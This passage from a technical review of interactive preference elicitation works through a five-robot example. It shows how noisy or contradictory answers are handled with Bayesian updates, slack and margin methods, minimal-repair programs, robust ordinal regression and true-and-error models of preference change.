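| Probability of picking P3 over P2 | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.083 |
| Product of the two | 0.057 | 0.110 | 0.064 |
| Probability after the answers | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The update that assumes error-free answers rules out every weight w from 0 to 1, because the first answer requires w to be above 0.667 and the second requires it to be below 0.5.

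After the Bayesian update, the recommendation is P2, which has an expected utility of 0.651, compared with 0.624 for P1 and 0.609 for P3. Although the decision-maker has rejected P2 twice, the probability of 0.6, the only weight that favours it, has risen from 0.33 to 0.48. If the weight is 0.6, the answers include two slips on close pairs, with gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Under each of the other weights, they include only one slip, but on a gap of 0.12, which is less likely under the logistic model than the two smaller slips together.

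If the decision-maker's utility really is linear, P2 is a sensible recommendation. It is also a safe compromise, because it is at most 0.06 worse than the best robot at any of the three weights. With a linear utility function, the solution that is best at the average weight, 0.61 here, always has the highest expected utility. A constant error rate of 10% would reduce the probability of w = 0.6 to 5%, but the average weight would still be 0.6, so the software would still recommend P2.

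Real problems have too many possible weights for a table like this. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) represents the estimate with 2,048 randomly drawn sets of weights and multiplies each set's probability by the likelihood of each new answer under those weights. Once a minority of the sets holds most of the probability, the program replaces the collection with copies, drawing the more probable sets more often. Copying cannot restore a set that has dropped out, so a run of slips in the answers could remove the weights closest to the truth.

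### When noise hides a wrong formula

The two answers could also both be correct. Suppose a robot with an energy saving of at least 0.6 can finish its shift without recharging, and the decision-maker's utility is the robot's speed, plus 0.3 if it can do this. P1 then has a utility of 0.90, P3 has 0.85 and P2 has 0.75, so this person will reject P2 every time.

If the software asks both questions four times and gets the same answers each time, the probability of w = 0.6 under the linear model is 84%. The more consistently the decision-maker rejects P2, the higher the probability the software assigns to P2 being the best robot. Estimating β from the same answers does not help, because the best fit is β = 0, which describes someone who guesses at random, even though the decision-maker has answered each question the same way every time.

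A posterior predictive check can expose the problem. The software draws a weight from its current estimate, simulates answers to the questions it has already asked, and repeats this many times. It then compares some feature of the real answers with the same feature of the simulated ones. Suppose the feature is how often the person rejects P2. Two rejections out of two would be unremarkable, because about 8% of the simulated sessions would have them, but eight out of eight would occur in only about one simulated session in 8,000. If the software's estimate of β is 0, a better feature to check is how often repeated answers match, because pure guessing would produce four identical answers on both pairs only once in 64 sessions.

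The check works only if the analyst picks a feature the model could get wrong, and it needs repeated questions, which a short session has little room for. It also cannot show what the right formula is, since a screen layout that always made P2 look bad would cause the same failure.

A more flexible model can avoid the problem, but it can also mistake wrong answers for real preferences. Quadt and colleagues learn a decision tree, which splits the range of each objective into regions and gives each region its own utility. Given the two answers about P2, the tree would divide the robots by speed into three groups, with P2 alone in the lowest-ranked one. That suits the decision-maker who cares about recharging. But someone with a linear utility function and a weight of 0.6 would answer both questions wrongly 11% of the time, and the tree would then rank their best robot last. The tree also has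 to learn from the answers that more of an objective is better, because that rule isn't built in.

### Other ways to tolerate errors

Some methods still cut away weights, but less strictly. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) allows each answer a margin of error δ, so a weight survives unless it makes the rejected option better than the chosen one by more than δ. With δ at 0.05, the choice of P1 over P2 requires w to be at least 0.556, and the choice of P3 over P2 requires it to be at most 0.625. The weights between these bounds survive both answers, and P2 is the best option for all of them. With δ at 0.03, no weights survive, so the margin has to suit the person.

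A support vector machine for ranking works out how much error to allow from the answers themselves. It looks for weights that put each chosen option ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and gives each answer a slack variable ξ for falling short:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C × Σξᵢ, subject to w · (chosenᵢ − rejectedᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. Without the margin and the first term, the smallest total slack for the two robot answers is 0.067, at w = 0.667. P1 and P2 tie at that weight, which satisfies the first answer, so all of the slack comes from the second.

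Slack does not guarantee a good ranking. Li and colleagues trained three learning-to-rank models on 50 error-free comparisons and scored the top 20 places of each ranking, with 1 as a perfect score. The support vector machine scored between 0.20 and 0.84, depending on the number of objectives, while a small neural network scored between 0.93 and 1.00. The network fits the logistic model, so a surprising answer worsens the fit but never makes the problem unsolvable.

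*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes a method that can reverse suspect answers. Each answer gets a variable that is 0 if the software accepts the answer and 1 if it reverses it, and the analyst limits the share of answers that can be wrong. If at most one of the two robot answers can be wrong, w is either below 0.5 or above 0.667, which rules out only the weights that favour P2. A reversal counts the same whether the options are close or far apart, so one large error is a better explanation than two small ones.

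Possibility theory lets the decision-maker say how certain they are of each answer. A weight that conflicts with an answer of confidence c can have a possibility of at most 1 − c, and if it conflicts with several answers, the lowest limit applies. Suppose the person is 0.9 confident in P1 over P2 and 0.4 confident in P3 over P2. Weights above 0.667 conflict only with the second answer, so they have a possibility of 0.6. All others conflict with the first, so they have at most 0.1. The gap between the highest possibility and 1, here 0.4, measures how strongly the answers conflict. The method needs no error probabilities, but it relies on people to know when they might be wrong.

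| Update after "P1 over P2" and "P3 over P2" | Best-supported weights | Best robot for them |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | none | none |
| Bayesian, β = 20, three weights | 0.6 | P2 |
| Margin of 0.05 | 0.556 to 0.625 | P2 |
| Smallest total slack | 0.667 | P1 and P2 tie |
| At most one answer wrong | below 0.5 or above 0.667 | P1, P3, P4 or P5 |
| Confidence of 0.9 and 0.4 | above 0.667 | P1 |

All of these methods except the first still work when answers contradict each other, but they recommend different robots. The choice between them depends on what kind of error is likely. A margin suits people who only confuse similar options, and allowing for reversals suits people who sometimes misread the screen.

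### Expected regret when there are too many solutions to list

Regret is the utility a person loses by getting one solution when another would have been better. Bourdache and colleagues average it over the current estimate of the weights:

expected regret of x against y = average of max(0, u(y) − u(x)).

P1 is better than P2 only at w = 0.8, by 0.06. After the two robot answers, that weight has a probability of 0.28, so the expected regret of choosing P2 over P1 is about 0.017. The software compares each solution with its strongest rival and recommends the one with the smallest expected regret. Here it recommends P2, with an expected regret of 0.017, compared with 0.044 for P1 and 0.055 for P3.

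The next question compares the recommended solution with its strongest rival, so the software would offer P2 and P1 again. If the person picks P1 a second time, the probability of w = 0.8 rises to 0.53, and the recommendation changes to P1. In this case, repeating the question leads to the right robot for the decision-maker who cares about recharging, even though the formula is still wrong.

Bourdache and colleagues designed the method for combinatorial problems, in which each solution combines many small decisions. One of their test problems involves choosing from 100 items with a limit on total weight, which allows about 2⁹⁹ selections. Comparing every pair of solutions is impossible, so the software starts with a short list of rivals and finds the solution with the smallest regret against them. It then searches all feasible solutions for that solution's strongest rival, adds it to the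 list, and repeats these steps until the strongest rival is already listed. The software draws 100 sets of preference weights from the current estimate and groups them into 20 clusters, which kept the wait between questions to about four seconds.

They tested this on 50 random versions of the problem with five objectives and up to 15 questions. The simulated person gave wrong answers 16% of the time at the lower noise level and 24% at the higher one. The final recommendations averaged at least 98% of the best possible utility at the lower level and at least 96% at the higher one. A method that assumes error-free answers finished in fewer questions, but with 24% wrong answers it never got above 94%, and in three quarters of the cases it stayed at or below 90%. On a second problem, assigning resources to people, the Bayesian method did less well, scoring about 86% in the worst case.

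This is good evidence that allowing for errors is worth a few extra questions. However, the simulated errors followed exactly the noise model that the update assumed. Every simulated person also cared about only one of the five objectives, which is unusual.

### Tests with simulated noise

Other researchers have added noise in different ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions*, had a simulated person give scores to solutions every 25 generations of an evolutionary search, which improves a population of solutions step by step. They multiplied each score by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of

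κ × (1 − current generation / last generation).

The errors therefore shrink during the search, as if the person were learning about the problem. The search ended further from the person's preferred solution as the researchers raised κ from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.5.

This kind of noise is rather mild. Lower scores are better in this study, so noise that multiplies the scores gives the best solutions the smallest errors. The noise also fades towards the end, when a real person may be tired and the remaining solutions are hardest to tell apart.

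In the learning-to-rank study, Li and colleagues reversed the answer to a comparison with probability exp(−κδ), where δ is the difference in utility and κ ranged from 1 to 200. One of their three algorithms performed worse under heavy noise but almost as well under mild noise as with none. The noise had no significant effect on the other two.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the formula models errors unrealistically. When two options have equal utility, it reverses the choice every time, whereas a realistic model would do so half the time. At κ = 10, a person with a weight of 0.6 would pick P3 over P2 67% of the time, and at κ = 1 they would pick P5 over P2 81% of the time. An algorithm that does equally well with answers like these can hardly be using them. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the search depending less on preferences in those two algorithms.

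How researchers measure success can make this worse. Li and colleagues measured how close the nearest solution in the final population came to the preferred one, so an algorithm that spreads its population over the whole Pareto front can score well without learning the person's preferences. This happened in a study by Quadt and colleagues, where a standard algorithm that asked no questions beat all three preference-learning methods when scored on the best solution in the final population. A fairer test would score the one solution the software recommends and include, for comparison, a version that ignores the person's answers.

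Quadt and colleagues also added normally distributed noise to the utilities of their artificial decision-makers. All three methods got worse as the noise increased but still performed fairly well at moderate levels. When answers were accurate, the best setting for choosing questions concentrated them on the region that looked best so far. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, a more balanced setting raised the utility of the best solution by 0.15 without lowering the average quality of the final population.

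Marquis, Gel and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Number of Interactions, Different Interaction Patterns, and Human Inconsistencies*, asked simulated people to pick the best and worst of six solutions. They varied whether most of the questions came early, in the middle, late or at both ends of the search. The problems had two to four objectives, and the simulated preferences were either linear or followed a Chebyshev function, which judges a solution by its worst weighted shortfall. The algorithm found very good solutions with a reasonable number of questions and coped with minor inconsistencies, and the timing of the questions made surprisingly little difference. But the simulated people knew their preferences from the start. A real person who is still learning what is achievable could answer early and late questions quite differently.

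Burnat compared choices between two solutions with a more demanding question, in which the person adjusts one objective until two solutions are equally good. The simulated adjustments had normally distributed errors, and the simulated choices had logistic errors. On the hardest problem, a program that mixed both kinds of question had an average regret of 2.82. A program that asked only for choices had an average regret of 3.90, no better than the 3.77 from asking nothing and weighting all objectives equally. With five runs per method and standard deviations of around 1, these differences could easily be due to chance.

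### What simulated answers leave out

In these experiments, the person's true utility function stays fixed and most errors are independent random draws, which leaves out anchoring, repeated misreadings and changes of mind. Ceyhan notes that many of the behavioural questions Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius raised in 1997 are still unresolved. A simulation that omits such behaviour can show that an update recovers from the errors it was designed to handle, but not how often people make those errors.

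Simulations can at least test what happens when the utility formula is wrong. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021) replaced the usual simple functions with more realistic ones and reached the conclusion in their title, *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Algorithms*. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested a program that assumed a Chebyshev function by giving it answers generated from a weighted sum, and argues that its method relies mainly on the order that the comparisons reveal. This second test is fairly mild because both functions reward improvement on any objective and neither has thresholds or hidden objectives.

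Newer work has not closed the gap. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports a study in which its method increased real users' confidence in the result, but it lists the need for consistent answers as a key limitation. Burnat leaves tests with real decision-makers to future work, as do Quadt and colleagues. An easier first step would be to replay recorded answers from experiments that repeated their questions. Researchers could update on each person's early answers and see which method best predicts the later ones, which would test the methods on errors that people actually made.

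## Finding and resolving contradictory statements

Software that allows for errors can tolerate a contradiction without alerting the decision-maker. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe this as the usual practice in machine learning, where conflicting data count as noise. In decision aiding, analysts are more likely to correct the conflict or deal with it openly, so they need to find the statements that cause it.

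Suppose someone choosing among the five robots makes four statements. If their utility is linear, each one limits the weight w on speed.

| Statement | Lead of the preferred robot | Requires w |
|---|---|---|
| P1 over P2 | 0.45w − 0.30 | above 0.667 |
| P3 over P2 | 0.20 − 0.40w | below 0.5 |
| P2 over P4 | 0.80w − 0.35 | above 0.4375 |
| P1 over P3 | 0.85w − 0.50 | above 0.588 |

The conflict is easy to see here because there is only one weight. The Amsterdam traffic settings had eleven objectives, and with that many, a set of statements can be contradictory even though any two of them are compatible. Software therefore tests for contradictions with a linear program. In the version that Hüllermeier and Słowiński give, the program looks for the largest lead ε that all the preferred options can have at once:

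maximize ε, subject to u(preferred) − u(other) ≥ ε for every statement.

If the largest ε is positive, at least one utility function fits everything the person said. For the four robot statements, the largest ε is −0.035, at w = 0.588, so no weight fits them all.

Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Approach to Preference Learning with Interaction Terms*, give each statement its own slack variable s instead:

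minimize Σsᵢ, subject to leadᵢ + sᵢ ≥ δ and sᵢ ≥ 0,

where δ is the lead that each preferred option should have. The statements are compatible if the smallest total is zero. With a negligible δ, the total for the robots is 0.067, the same as for the first two statements alone, and all of it goes to P3 over P2. The first program spreads the error equally between P3 over P2 and P1 over P2. Both programs detect the contradiction, but they disagree about where the error lies, and neither one looks for the fewest statements to give up.

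### The smallest sets of statements to remove

Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, find those sets with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each statement gets a variable y, which is 0 if the software keeps the statement and 1 if it removes it:

minimize Σyᵢ, subject to leadᵢ + M × yᵢ ≥ δ.

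M is a number large enough that a removed statement no longer restricts anything. For the robots, the program removes P3 over P2, which leaves weights above 0.667. The software then rules out that solution by requiring the y values of the removed set to sum to at most one less than the set's size, and solves the program again. This time the program removes both P1 over P2 and P1 over P3, which leaves weights between 0.4375 and 0.5. A third attempt finds no solution, so these are the only two minimal repairs.

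The statements contain two conflicts, because P3 over P2 is incompatible with P1 over P2 and also with P1 over P3. A repair has to remove at least one statement from each conflict, so it can remove either P3 over P2 alone or both P1 over P2 and P1 over P3. Mousseau and colleagues list larger repairs too, because a person may rather give up two unimportant statements than one important one.

Their procedure runs as soon as a new statement causes a contradiction. Removing that statement would always restore consistency, so the program keeps it and looks for older statements to remove instead. A second algorithm does this with ordinary linear programs. Suppose P3 over P2 came last. The software keeps the other three statements as constraints and maximizes P3's lead over P2. The maximum is −0.067, at w = 0.667, so P3 still scores below P2. The statement P1 over P2 prevents a larger lead. Removing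 it raises the maximum to −0.035, where P1 over P3 becomes the limit. Removing both raises the maximum to 0.025, which is positive, so the software has found the two-statement repair.

Mousseau and colleagues illustrate the method with 39 firms that a bank has to sort into five risk categories. The data come from a real application, but the session is invented. When the decision-maker puts firm 31 in the second-riskiest category, the statements become contradictory, and the software finds three ways to restore consistency: reconsider firm 31, the earlier classification of firm 1 as low-risk, or a statement about the relative importance of two criteria. The decision-maker chooses to allow firm 31 in the middle category as well.

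The decision-maker then asks why firm 39 cannot go in the middle category. The software adds that classification as if it were a new statement and looks for what it contradicts, which again includes the classification of firm 1. A statement that keeps appearing in different conflicts is a good one to re-examine, and a person would struggle to spot it without help.

### Deciding which statements to give up

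The repair that removes the fewest constraints is not always the most believable. *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2006) gives an example in which that repair would have changed a classification the decision-maker was absolutely confident about. In the paper's method, decision-makers say how confident they are in each statement. The software can then look first for repairs among the statements they are least confident about, or give each statement a penalty and look for the repair with the lowest total. A repair can also widen a classification, for instance from one category to two, which preserves part of what the person said.

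The same idea can reverse the result for the robots. If removing the statement that P3 is preferred to P2 carries a penalty of 3 and removing any other statement carries a penalty of 1, then removing the two statements that favour P1 gives a lower total penalty, and the recommendation changes from P1 to P3.

Gilbert and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate how likely each statement is. Their program starts with the likeliest statement, adds the others in order, and drops any that would cause a contradiction. This is quick, but a wrong statement added early can cause the program to drop several correct ones.

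Removing the oldest statements first is even simpler. If the robot statements came in the order of the table, the software would remove P1 over P2 first. That would not resolve the conflict, so it would remove P3 over P2 next. Removing P1 over P2 would have been unnecessary, since it is compatible with the two remaining statements. Age is a sensible guide only if there is reason to think the person's preferences have changed.

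An analyst can also keep every statement and accept some error. Hüllermeier and Słowiński list this as one of three options; the other two are revising statements and adopting a more complex model. In the robot example, the smallest error that works for every statement is 0.035, at w = 0.588. P2 is the best robot at that weight, although the person ranked it below both P1 and P3.

| Response to the contradiction | Statements given up | Robots that can be best |
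|---|---|---|
| Remove the fewest | P3 over P2 | P1 |
| Remove the oldest first | P1 over P2, P3 over P2 | P1 or P2 |
| Penalty of 3 for P3 over P2, 1 for the rest | P1 over P2, P1 over P3 | P3 |
| Keep all, with the smallest error | none | P2 |
| Allow a non-linear additive utility | none | P1 or P5 |

### When the formula is at fault

The last row of the table is possible because the four statements do not form a cycle and are all consistent with the order P1, P3, P2, P4. The decision-maker who gives a bonus to robots that can finish a shift without recharging has this order, with P4 last at a utility of 0.60. All four statements are true, and the contradiction arises only because the software treats each extra 0.1 of energy saving as worth the same.

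Removing the statement "P3 over P2" still leads to the right robot for this person, P1. But if P1 later went out of production, for example, the software would recommend P2 as the replacement, although P3 is better by 0.10.

A general additive utility function avoids this. It adds a value for speed to a value for energy saving, but neither value has to rise in a straight line. The unknowns are the values of the scores that occur, such as a speed of 0.55, and the only requirement is that a better score is never worth less than a worse one. The test for contradictions is still a linear program, and the four robot statements pass it.

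With this extra freedom, the software can no longer rule out P5, because no statement mentions it and its energy saving of 0.95 could be worth almost any amount. Slips also become harder to detect. If the utility function can take any form in which more is better, it can fit any ranking that does not put a dominated option above the one that dominates it, so only a circle or a dominated choice would count as a contradiction.

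A compromise is to make the model more complex only when the simple one fails. Gilbert and colleagues study problems where each option is a set of items, and their simplest model gives every item a separate value. If that model does not fit, they add values for pairs of items, then for larger combinations, until the total slack is zero. But a single careless answer can also make the simple model fail, so it would be worth repeating the question that produced a suspicious answer before adopting a more complex model.

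### Conclusions that hold for every compatible utility function

Many utility functions may fit the statements that remain after a repair. Robust ordinal regression keeps all of them instead of picking one. Option a is necessarily preferred to option b if every compatible function gives a at least as much utility as b, and possibly preferred if at least one does. The software checks each relation with a linear program. For necessary preference, it searches for a compatible function that gives b more utility than a, and the relation holds if none exists. For possible preference, it searches for one that gives a at least as much utility as b. According to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, the two relations are meaningful only if at least one function is compatible, so the software has to resolve any contradiction first.

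The method suggests a way to report an unresolved conflict. Under the linear model, the smallest repair of the robot statements makes P1 the best, and the alternative repair makes P3 the best. The software could therefore tell the decision-maker that the choice is between P1 and P3 and depends on which statements they stand by. It could also show them that pair again, with the sides swapped, because their answer would support one of the two repairs.

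Branke, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization driven by robust ordinal regression*, built the approach into an evolutionary search called NEMO. Every few generations, the program randomly picks a pair of solutions whose order the earlier answers have not settled, and asks the person which is better. Each possible answer agrees with at least one compatible function, so neither can produce an incompatible comparison.

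This rule prevents contradictions, but not the errors that cause them. Under the linear model, the single answer P1 over P2 means the weight on speed must be above 0.667, which settles the order of all five robots. A program following the rule would have no questions left. If the answer was a slip, nothing could correct it, and the person who cares about recharging would never get to say they prefer P3 to P2.

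An experiment by Branke and colleagues shows the result of combining this rule with the wrong formula. Their simulated user made no errors but had a Chebyshev utility function, and no weighted sum could select the solution the user wanted. With a linear model, NEMO improved quickly at first, then got worse and settled in a corner of the Pareto front, away from the preferred solution. There was no warning from a contradiction. With a general additive model, NEMO found the right area.

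When the simulated user did have linear preferences, the general model performed worse than the linear one, even with ten times as many comparisons. These results are averages over only four runs, but they fit the robot example, in which a more flexible model leaves more options open. A reasonable precaution with a simple model is to occasionally ask about a pair for which the answer already follows from the model, because an unexpected answer would reveal that something is wrong.

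### Showing people their contradictions

All the automatic repairs involve guessing what the decision-maker would say about the conflict. Asking them could be more accurate, because they may remember misreading a column or know about an objective that the model leaves out. But people may also change an answer that reflected what they wanted because the software flagged it as inconsistent.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested how people react when their choices break rules they have endorsed. They presented subjects with six rules for choosing between gambles, such as transitivity, which forbids circular choices. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it make choices for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between gambles designed to make violations likely. Finally, they saw any rule they had endorsed next to the choices that broke it. They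 could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Subjects wanted their choices to follow the rules about 85% of the time. When they had broken a rule they wanted to follow, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the inconsistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

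In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar procedure to measure people's willingness to take risks. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, pointed out inconsistent choices and let the students reconsider. Benjamin and colleagues report that the reconsidered choices were, on average, more consistent with all but one of the rules of expected utility theory.

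People would become more consistent after such a confrontation whether they were correcting errors or giving in to pressure, so greater consistency alone cannot show which happened. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure the pressure by including a reversed version of each rule, for instance that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Subjects wanted to follow the reversed rules only about 10% of the time and were much more likely to give them up after a conflict. This rules out blind agreement with whatever the experimenter presents, but subjects may still have wanted to look sensible, because people can easily tell which version of a rule a sensible person would follow.

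The results also depend on the rule. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data for each rule separately. People were more likely to correct their choices for the real rule than for its reversed version in only two cases: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Bayle and colleagues repeated the experiment for this second rule with 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, but with smaller effects.

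For the other four rules, they found no evidence that people saw their violations as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of complicated rules even when someone points them out. That explanation is plausible for rules about combinations of gambles, but less so for one of the four, which only requires making the same choice whenever the same pair appears. People may see nothing wrong with varying their answer when two options are almost equally good. If so, pointing out a changed answer on a close pair will achieve little.

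There is also evidence that people can resist persuasion. Under the independence rule of expected utility theory, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one a person prefers. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that subjects kept violating this rule after reading arguments for it, and Humphrey and Kruse replicated the finding in 2024, as Bayle and colleagues recount. At least some violations therefore seem to be what people want.

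These experiments give more support for confronting people about circular choices than about other contradictions. The four robot statements break none of the six rules and conflict only with a linear formula, which the decision-maker never endorsed and may not know about. Telling this person they have contradicted themselves would be wrong, and might lead them to withdraw a true statement.

The software could instead display a message that its current formula can't reproduce all four answers, and offer three explanations: P3 over P2 was a mistake, both statements in favour of P1 were mistakes, or all four answers are right. If the person says all four are right, the software should try a more flexible formula. In the bank example, the decision-maker has to reconsider one of three statements and has no option to keep them all. Listing the smallest repair first could also steer people towards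 it, so the order should vary.

Agreement with a suggested correction is weak evidence that the correction is right, since participants in Wu's experiment usually accepted a switched answer as their own. A better test is to ask the same question again later, in a new layout and without showing the earlier answers. If the revisions corrected real slips, they should predict the later answers better than the originals do. Until then, the software should store both versions and note which one followed a confrontation. It should not count the revision as a second independent answer, since the person gave it while looking at the first.

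## Telling random error from a real change of preference

A decision-maker who picks P3 over P4 early on and P4 over P3 later may have changed their mind, or one of the two answers may have been a slip. Suppose they pick the wrong robot in this pair 10% of the time, and that there was a 10% chance of a real change between the early and the late questions. If they were equally likely to prefer either robot at the start, Bayes' rule gives these results:

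| Answers, in order | Probability that the preference changed |
|---|---|
| P3, then P4 | 34% |
| P3, then P4 twice | 47% |
| P3 twice, then P4 twice | 82% |

After a single reversal, error is still more likely than a real change of preference. Repeating the late question is of limited help, because the early answer could have been the error. Two matching early answers followed by two late answers that both reverse them are much better evidence, but only if the options are far enough apart. On a pair with a 31% error rate, such as P2 and P3 for someone with a weight of 0.6 on speed, the same four answers would raise the probability of a real change from 10% to only 22%.

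### Repeats close together and far apart

The true-and-error model uses the timing of repeated questions to estimate error and change separately. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed it over many experiments, and Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the formulas. At any moment the person truly prefers either X or Y, but each time they see the pair they give the wrong answer with probability e. The true preference can change between blocks of questions but not within one, so a block has to be short. If the person sees the pair twice in every block and truly prefers X in a share p of the blocks, then

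P(X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(Y both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The last line does not contain p, so the share of mismatched answers within blocks is enough to determine the error rate e. If that share is 18%, e is 0.1.

Answers from distant blocks can also differ because the preference has changed. Let c be the probability that the true preference is different in the two blocks. If it is the same, the answers differ 18% of the time, as before. If it is different, the answers differ unless exactly one of them is a slip, which means 82% of the time. Overall, the probability of different answers is

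0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c = 0.18 + 0.64c.

If answers given far apart in time differ 34% of the time, then 0.18 + 0.64c = 0.34 and c is 0.25, which means the person's true preference had changed in about a quarter of these comparisons. The estimate does not count preferences that changed and then changed back between the two answers.

An overall rate of odd answers can hide whether they come from random error or a real preference. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, invent two people who answer two versions of a question in each of 20 blocks. One option in each version is dominated. Jane picks it 13 times out of 40 and Joe 12 times. Jane picks it once in nine blocks and twice in only two. Her two answers differ in nine blocks, which implies an error rate of 34%, and random error alone would then lead her to pick the dominated option twice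 in about two blocks. Joe picks it once in four blocks and twice in another four. His error rate is only 11%, so random error would almost never lead him to pick it twice in the same block. Under the model, he truly preferred the dominated option in about 24% of the blocks, perhaps because he took a while to learn to avoid it.

The timing of reversals can also show what kind of change is happening. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, compare four possibilities: a fixed preference, a new one drawn for every answer, a new one drawn for every block, and one that changes gradually. The table gives the results of each for a single pair of options with a 10% error rate. In every row but the first, the person prefers each option half the time in the long run.

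| What varies | Mismatches in the same block | In the next block | Ten blocks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the errors | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| A new preference for every answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A new preference for every block | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| A 10% chance of switching after each block | 18% | 24% | 47% |

Only gradual drift in preferences makes a person's answers to the same question differ more and more often as the repetitions get further apart. Birnbaum looked for this pattern in 22 students who chose between gambles with three equally likely prizes. Each student saw 12 pairs of gambles twice in each of 30 blocks, with the sides swapped, so every pair came up 60 times. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more often when the blocks were further apart, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed. The students finished within two hours and learned nothing new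 about the gambles in that time, so preferences can apparently shift during a single sitting.

### What the model assumes

The estimate of c depends on three assumptions: the preference stays the same within a block, errors are independent of one another, and a person who prefers X is as likely to make an error as one who prefers Y. Some violations can be detected in the data, because under these assumptions "X, then Y" should be as common within blocks as "Y, then X", and mismatches should make up less than half of the pairs. Birnbaum and colleagues test the model's fit before drawing conclusions. In the 2021 experiment, the model failed for three of the 22 students, more than chance would explain.

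Memory is a more awkward problem because it can make a fixed preference look like a changing one. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the preference never changes, but on half of the close repeats the person remembers their first answer and gives it again. Answers then differ on only 9% of close repeats, but on 18% of distant ones. The analyst would solve 0.09 + 0.82c = 0.18 and conclude that the preference was different in 11% of the comparisons. Memories that fade over several blocks would make mismatches rise with distance, as drift does.

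Researchers can make earlier answers harder to remember by asking many similar questions before repeating one. In one of their studies, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other questions between any two showings of the same pair. Each block in the 2021 experiment had only 26 questions, which makes remembering easier, although that many questions about similar gambles would be hard to keep apart. Memory is a bigger problem in an elicitation session of 20 questions. Swapping the sides and changing the order of the objectives would help, but the software should not rely much on a small difference between close and distant repeats.

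The model also treats any variation within a block as error. Someone who weighs speed slightly differently each time they look at a pair, as in the random utility weights model, would get a high estimated error rate even if they made no mistakes.

### A change of tastes or a change of scale

Choice modellers distinguish a change in tastes (the weights in the utility function) from a change in scale (β in the logistic model). The log-odds of a choice, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal β times the utility gap, so halving β halves the log-odds for every pair and moves every choice rate towards 50%. Changing a weight affects some pairs more than others and can move their choice rates in opposite directions. The table shows both changes for a decision-maker who starts with a weight of 0.6 on speed. In the last column, they have learned that the depot has only two chargers.

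| Choice | At first (w = 0.6, β = 20) | β falls to 10 | w falls to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 over P1 | 65% | 57% | 95% |
| P2 over P3 | 69% | 60% | 23% |
| P3 over P4 | 86% | 71% | 45% |
| P4 over P5 | 83% | 69% | 52% |

A lower β cannot turn a majority for P2 into a majority for P3, so a fall in P2's share from 69% to 23% must have another cause. To test this formally, an analyst can fit two models to the early and late answers together. The first uses the same weights for both periods but a separate β for each, and the second also lets the weights differ. The comparison is evidence of a change of tastes only if the second model fits clearly better.

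The true-and-error estimate also has to allow for a change in noise. Suppose fatigue raises the error rate from 10% early on to 20% later, while the preference stays the same. An early and a late answer then differ with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. An analyst who measured the error rate only at the start would expect 18% and attribute the other 8 points to a change of preference, estimating c at about 0.13. Close repeats late in the session would reveal the higher error rate, because 32% of them would differ.

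Practice made choices more consistent in the study by Spicer and colleagues, but it can also change which options people pick. One of Birnbaum's students changed in both respects. For the first 21 blocks, the student gave matching answers on 7 to 11 of the 12 pairs and often chose the safer gambles. The student then switched to a different pattern and gave matching answers on all 12 pairs in each of the last eight blocks. The new choices were circular, as happens when someone always takes the gamble more likely to pay the higher prize.

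This was a real change under Birnbaum and Wan's definition, which includes any change in how a person evaluates, weighs or combines information. But after more than 500 questions, the student may have found a rule that made the task quicker. Two other students gave matching answers 99% of the time and chose the dominated gamble in every attention check, apparently because they always took the safer option. A "true" preference in this model is therefore a stable way of answering. If the decision-maker has started using a shortcut, the software should offer a break before it updates the weights.

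### Apparent change after a choice

The longest-running mistake of this kind comes from research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one down. For five decades, psychologists took this spreading as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify a choice.

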